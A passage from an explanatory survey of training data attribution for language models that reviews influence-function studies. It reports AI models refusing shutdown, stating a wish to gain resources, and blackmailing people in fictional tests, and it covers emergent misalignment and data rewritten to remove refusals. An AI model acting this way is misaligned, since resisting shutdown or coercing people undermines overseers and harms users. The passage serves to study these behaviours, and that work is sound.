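Grosse and colleagues wanted to learn whether a model that talks about survival or power is imitating or planning, so they examined three answers: the shutdown refusal, a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and a statement that the assistant wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. The paperclip plan echoes a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal with disastrous results.

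In the largest model, the top texts for the shutdown refusal were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines, often with some desire for self-preservation. For the other two answers, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. In the smallest model, the top texts again shared words with the answers. The example for the paperclip plan repeated the word "paper" over and over, and the example for the superintelligence answer came from a page about Minecraft servers that told players to gather resources and defend themselves.

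None of the top texts contained sentences nearly identical to those in the answers. The team concluded that the model was imitating how such characters behave instead of copying their words. If the answers had come from planning, the team might have expected texts about complex plans to rank highly, but they found none among the top texts.

They called this weak evidence against planning. A model might have learned to plan from a huge number of texts, each with too little influence to reach the top of the list. In that case, texts about planning would also be missing from the top of the list. They preferred imitation because it is the simpler explanation that fits the results.

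In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a related question by changing the training data and measuring behaviour. They concluded that older Claude models blackmailed people in fictional tests largely because safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such texts can change the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which texts first caused it.

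### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model solves a mathematics problem by retrieving the answer or by applying a method. They computed EK-FAC influence scores for 5 million pretraining documents, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating $(7-4)\times 7$ or the slope of a line through two points.

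They then searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for each question, the top 0.01%, to see whether the answer was there.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's figure for facts is probably lower because its questions were harder, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. The sample did contain many of the answers to the mathematics questions. Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

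The documents that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. Documents with the method for finding a slope, in code or as a formula, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Most factual questions had no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Similar wording therefore can't fully explain the overlap, although the layout of the steps accounted for part of it.

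The main weakness is that the study sampled only a small part of the training data. The models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, in which case the top 500 would be weak evidence of how they reason. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, especially as the top documents were so relevant. In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematics than for facts, which fits their account poorly because one might expect a general method to draw on a wider range of documents. They suggested that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but also that the result might be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence had nothing to do with that question. Like the 2023 study, theirs left out the attention layers, where other research has located some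 forms of reasoning.

### From documents to regions of the corpus

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged influence scores over large groups of documents because they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to show which data support an ability. They studied OLMo3-7B, a model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published its training data. They sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and used TrackStar to score each document's influence on four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and the other two test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology.

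SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the 576 groups had a correlation of about 0.2 or less with the patterns for the other three benchmarks, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature, writing about social life, and question-and-answer formats helped on SocialIQA, while technical documentation mattered more for the other three. So social reasoning had less in common with social-science knowledge than social-science knowledge had with science and technology. The most influential group for SocialIQA was an odd combination, literature in the format of customer support, and consisted largely of short texts with a lot of dialogue.

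Matlin and colleagues checked these scores using unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. According to the study's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), they made the model unlearn the 200 documents in each topic with the most influence on a benchmark and, separately, 1,000 random documents from the same topic. They ran each version three times.

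On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents reduced accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones, even though there were five times as many random documents. The extra loss was only about 0.2 points on each of the two knowledge benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents reduced accuracy slightly more. The check therefore supports the scores for social reasoning but gives little support for those on the other three benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues repeated the check on two other models with public training data and again found selective damage, but different groups of text mattered in each corpus.

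## Do the highest-scoring examples really cause the output?

A high influence score might mean that a text is relevant to the output, that removing it would change the output, or that editing it is a good way to change the model. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a copy of the opening line of *Anna Karenina* is plainly relevant when a model recites that line, but it had almost no influence in Grosse and colleagues' test.

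### Relevance

Readers can usually find some connection between top-ranked texts and the query, so reading alone is a weak test. A stronger test needs an answer key, a set of texts known to have taught the model the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built such keys for four grammatical patterns and about 300 facts. They searched the corpus for sentences with the chosen pattern or fact, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. If only the first model got a test item right, they took those sentences to be the source of the correct answer. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for that item came from the key.

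The models followed the design of GPT-2. Those trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million parameters. The two largest training sets, 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, were used for models with 356 million parameters. A model passed a grammar item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". To pass an item about a fact, it had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings.

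Removing the sentences lowered accuracy more for grammar than for facts. With the 5.6-billion-token corpus, accuracy on reflexives such as "himself" fell from 75% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy on facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with that corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts without the sentences but gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss of rival answers, since a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the Czech capital. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, so some of the changes in both directions may be chance. The answer key is therefore less reliable for facts than for grammar.

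The researchers tested TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. All three methods used compressed gradients scaled to equal length, and ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by how much more each sentence supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table gives the average share of the top ten sentences that came from the answer key.

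| Grammatical pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best method found at most 35% on the openly licensed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best there, with K-FAC close behind.

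BM25, which only matches words, scored 100% on reflexives, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the word that matters. It tied with K-FAC on question word order and did worse on everything else. The test was unfair to BM25 on facts, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves little but a search for "France". BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked texts by the correct sentence alone. K-FAC, however, needed the incorrect sentence to do well on reflexives and on words like "anymore". Someone tracing an ordinary chatbot answer usually has no matching wrong answer to subtract.

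Many of the sentences outside the key were still related to the query. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The misses on facts were less relevant. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

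A text that states a fact may also not be the text that most affects whether the model produces that fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al.) found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that change the model's predictions. So a search engine may be better for finding a citation.

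The ranking of training examples also depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but rankings based on different kinds (gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words) had little in common.

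### Removing one text

Early tests of removing high-scoring examples from language models' training data were discouraging. According to *Concept Influence*, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, first posted in 2024) showed that a large score can accompany a negligible change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among studies in which deleting or repeating high-scoring examples had little advantage over doing the same to random ones.

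The effect of a single text is also hard to measure. Two training runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or read the data in a different order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to this randomness. If accuracy varies by one percentage point between runs on the same data, a single retraining can't reveal an effect of 0.05 points. A researcher has to average over many runs or remove more text at once.

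### Removing many texts

A group of texts can matter a great deal even when no single member does. Suppose a very simple model predicts the next word by counting. If a phrase appears once in each of 100 training texts, and "Paris" follows it in 50 of them, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. Removing one of those 50 texts lowers the probability only to 49/99, or about 0.495, but removing all 50 lowers it to zero.

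Adding up the influence scores would predict only half the true drop. Each score is a slope, and here each predicts a drop of 0.005, so the 50 scores add up to 0.25. The first removal does little because the model can still learn the same thing from the other 49 texts, and later removals do more as fewer texts remain.

The best evidence that high-scoring texts matter as a group comes from the retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. The researchers trained five language models with 67 million parameters each on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for its effect on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They retrained each model from the same starting parameters with the same data order, which controls for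 much of the randomness. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similarly common words.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns in all five models, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that BM25 had picked lowered accuracy less. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself also had a smaller effect for the five patterns common enough to test. Removing the high-scoring sentences for one pattern mainly affected that pattern, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on any other.

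These results make the "misses" in Sindlinger and colleagues' test look less like errors, since a sentence can help teach a pattern without containing it. But the models were tiny, and the largest losses were generally on patterns they had barely learned, including one on which the original models scored only 31%. The experiment also doesn't show whether any particular sentence among the 60,000 mattered.

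### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Luo and colleagues tested whether high scores help developers change a model through its fine-tuning data. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples for four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the top 2.5% of examples, which should encourage abstention, and the bottom 2.5%, which should discourage it. They then retrained each model from the same starting point after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers.

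Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects, and sometimes moved behaviour in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting worked much better. The model abstained more often when Luo and colleagues kept each question but replaced its answer with a refusal to guess, and less often when they replaced the answer with an attempt to answer. Both changes were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

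One of the bottom-ranked examples shows why rewriting an answer might help more than deleting it. A user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer compares them anyway. The question is well suited to teaching a model to abstain, but the original answer teaches the opposite. Rewriting the answer would teach the model to abstain, whereas deleting the example would only remove the bad answer from training.

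A repeat of the experiment tested refusals of harmful requests on the largest model, OLMo2-7B. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where a higher score means safer. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that should have discouraged it raised the score to 0.863. Rewriting the top-ranked examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631.

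The advantage over random examples nearly disappeared on harmful requests from another benchmark, WildJailbreak. The same rewriting lowered the score there from 0.792 to 0.334 for the top-ranked examples and to 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting examples to refuse also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks that it still answers harmless questions, from 0.516 to 0.252.

Although rewriting succeeded, Luo and colleagues point out that a new answer gives the example a new gradient, so the original influence score doesn't predict the rewrite's effect. Their results suggest that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when the scores fail to predict the effect of deleting or repeating an example.

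### Tracing a trait

The query may be part of the difficulty. An answer has a topic, a style and particular wording as well as the trait a researcher is worried about. *Concept Influence* describes a way to trace the trait itself. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction $v$ in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or flattery. The method keeps the influence formula but replaces the log-probability of an answer with $f_v(\theta) = v^\top a(x,\theta)$, which measures how far the activations $a$ for a text $x$ point along that direction.

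The FAR.AI team and their co-authors tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, objectionable opinions and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained the model, and had another language model rate its answers from 0 to 100 for each trait.

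Removing the top examples substantially reduced the trait in every case, and the new method did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a score of about 1, while training on the selected examples produced a score roughly ten times as high. The model's answer to one query about revenge also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while the new method linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

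This is a favourable test, because half of each dataset was bad by design and all the bad examples were of one kind. It still shows that deletion can work when the behaviour has a concentrated source.

Simpler probes often did nearly as well. The fastest, Vector Filter, measures how far each training example's activations point along $v$ and computes no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to estimate the curvature. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths solutions, which made a model more "evil" without looking evil themselves. A slower probe, which subtracts the activations for the model's own answer to the same prompt, did better on these solutions but was still less reliable than influence functions.

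Vector Filter did best overall on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations in which only 2% to 3% of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. All these "evil" scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale, so there was little harm to remove.

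Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted. During DPO (direct preference optimisation), a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and retraining the model significantly reduced this behaviour.

### Traits without a clear source

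Filtering is less likely to work when a trait is spread thinly across a dataset. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests that fine-tuning data may lead a model to play a particular character, and that the model then adopts that character's other traits even if no example left after filtering shows them.

Subliminal learning is an extreme case. In an example from Anthropic, a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls. A person reading the numbers would find nothing to remove. Attribution could help in principle, since it doesn't depend on what a text appears to be about. But *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods worked for some combinations of model and preference and failed for others, with no consistent explanation.

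### What the scores are meant to predict

Defenders of influence functions can reply that many of these tests check for something the scores don't measure. The scores approximate the PBRF, a small shift in a model that has already finished training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* therefore treats a score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, and uses retraining as a separate check. But Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of thousands of examples throughout fine-tuning, which is a much larger change than the formula describes.

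This reply explains why a score can be calculated correctly and still be a poor forecast. The scores are more useful for suggesting experiments. Few linguists would have guessed which 60,000 sentences to remove, but researchers could use the scores to select them and then retrain the model to test whether they mattered.

### Access to training data

Computing influence scores requires the training data, which most developers withhold even when they publish the model's parameters. Outside researchers therefore study small models they train themselves, or a few with public data, such as OLMo. Those who fine-tune a model like Qwen or Llama can score the examples they added, but not the pretraining data a trait may have originally come from. For a closed model like Claude, only the developer has both the parameters and the data.
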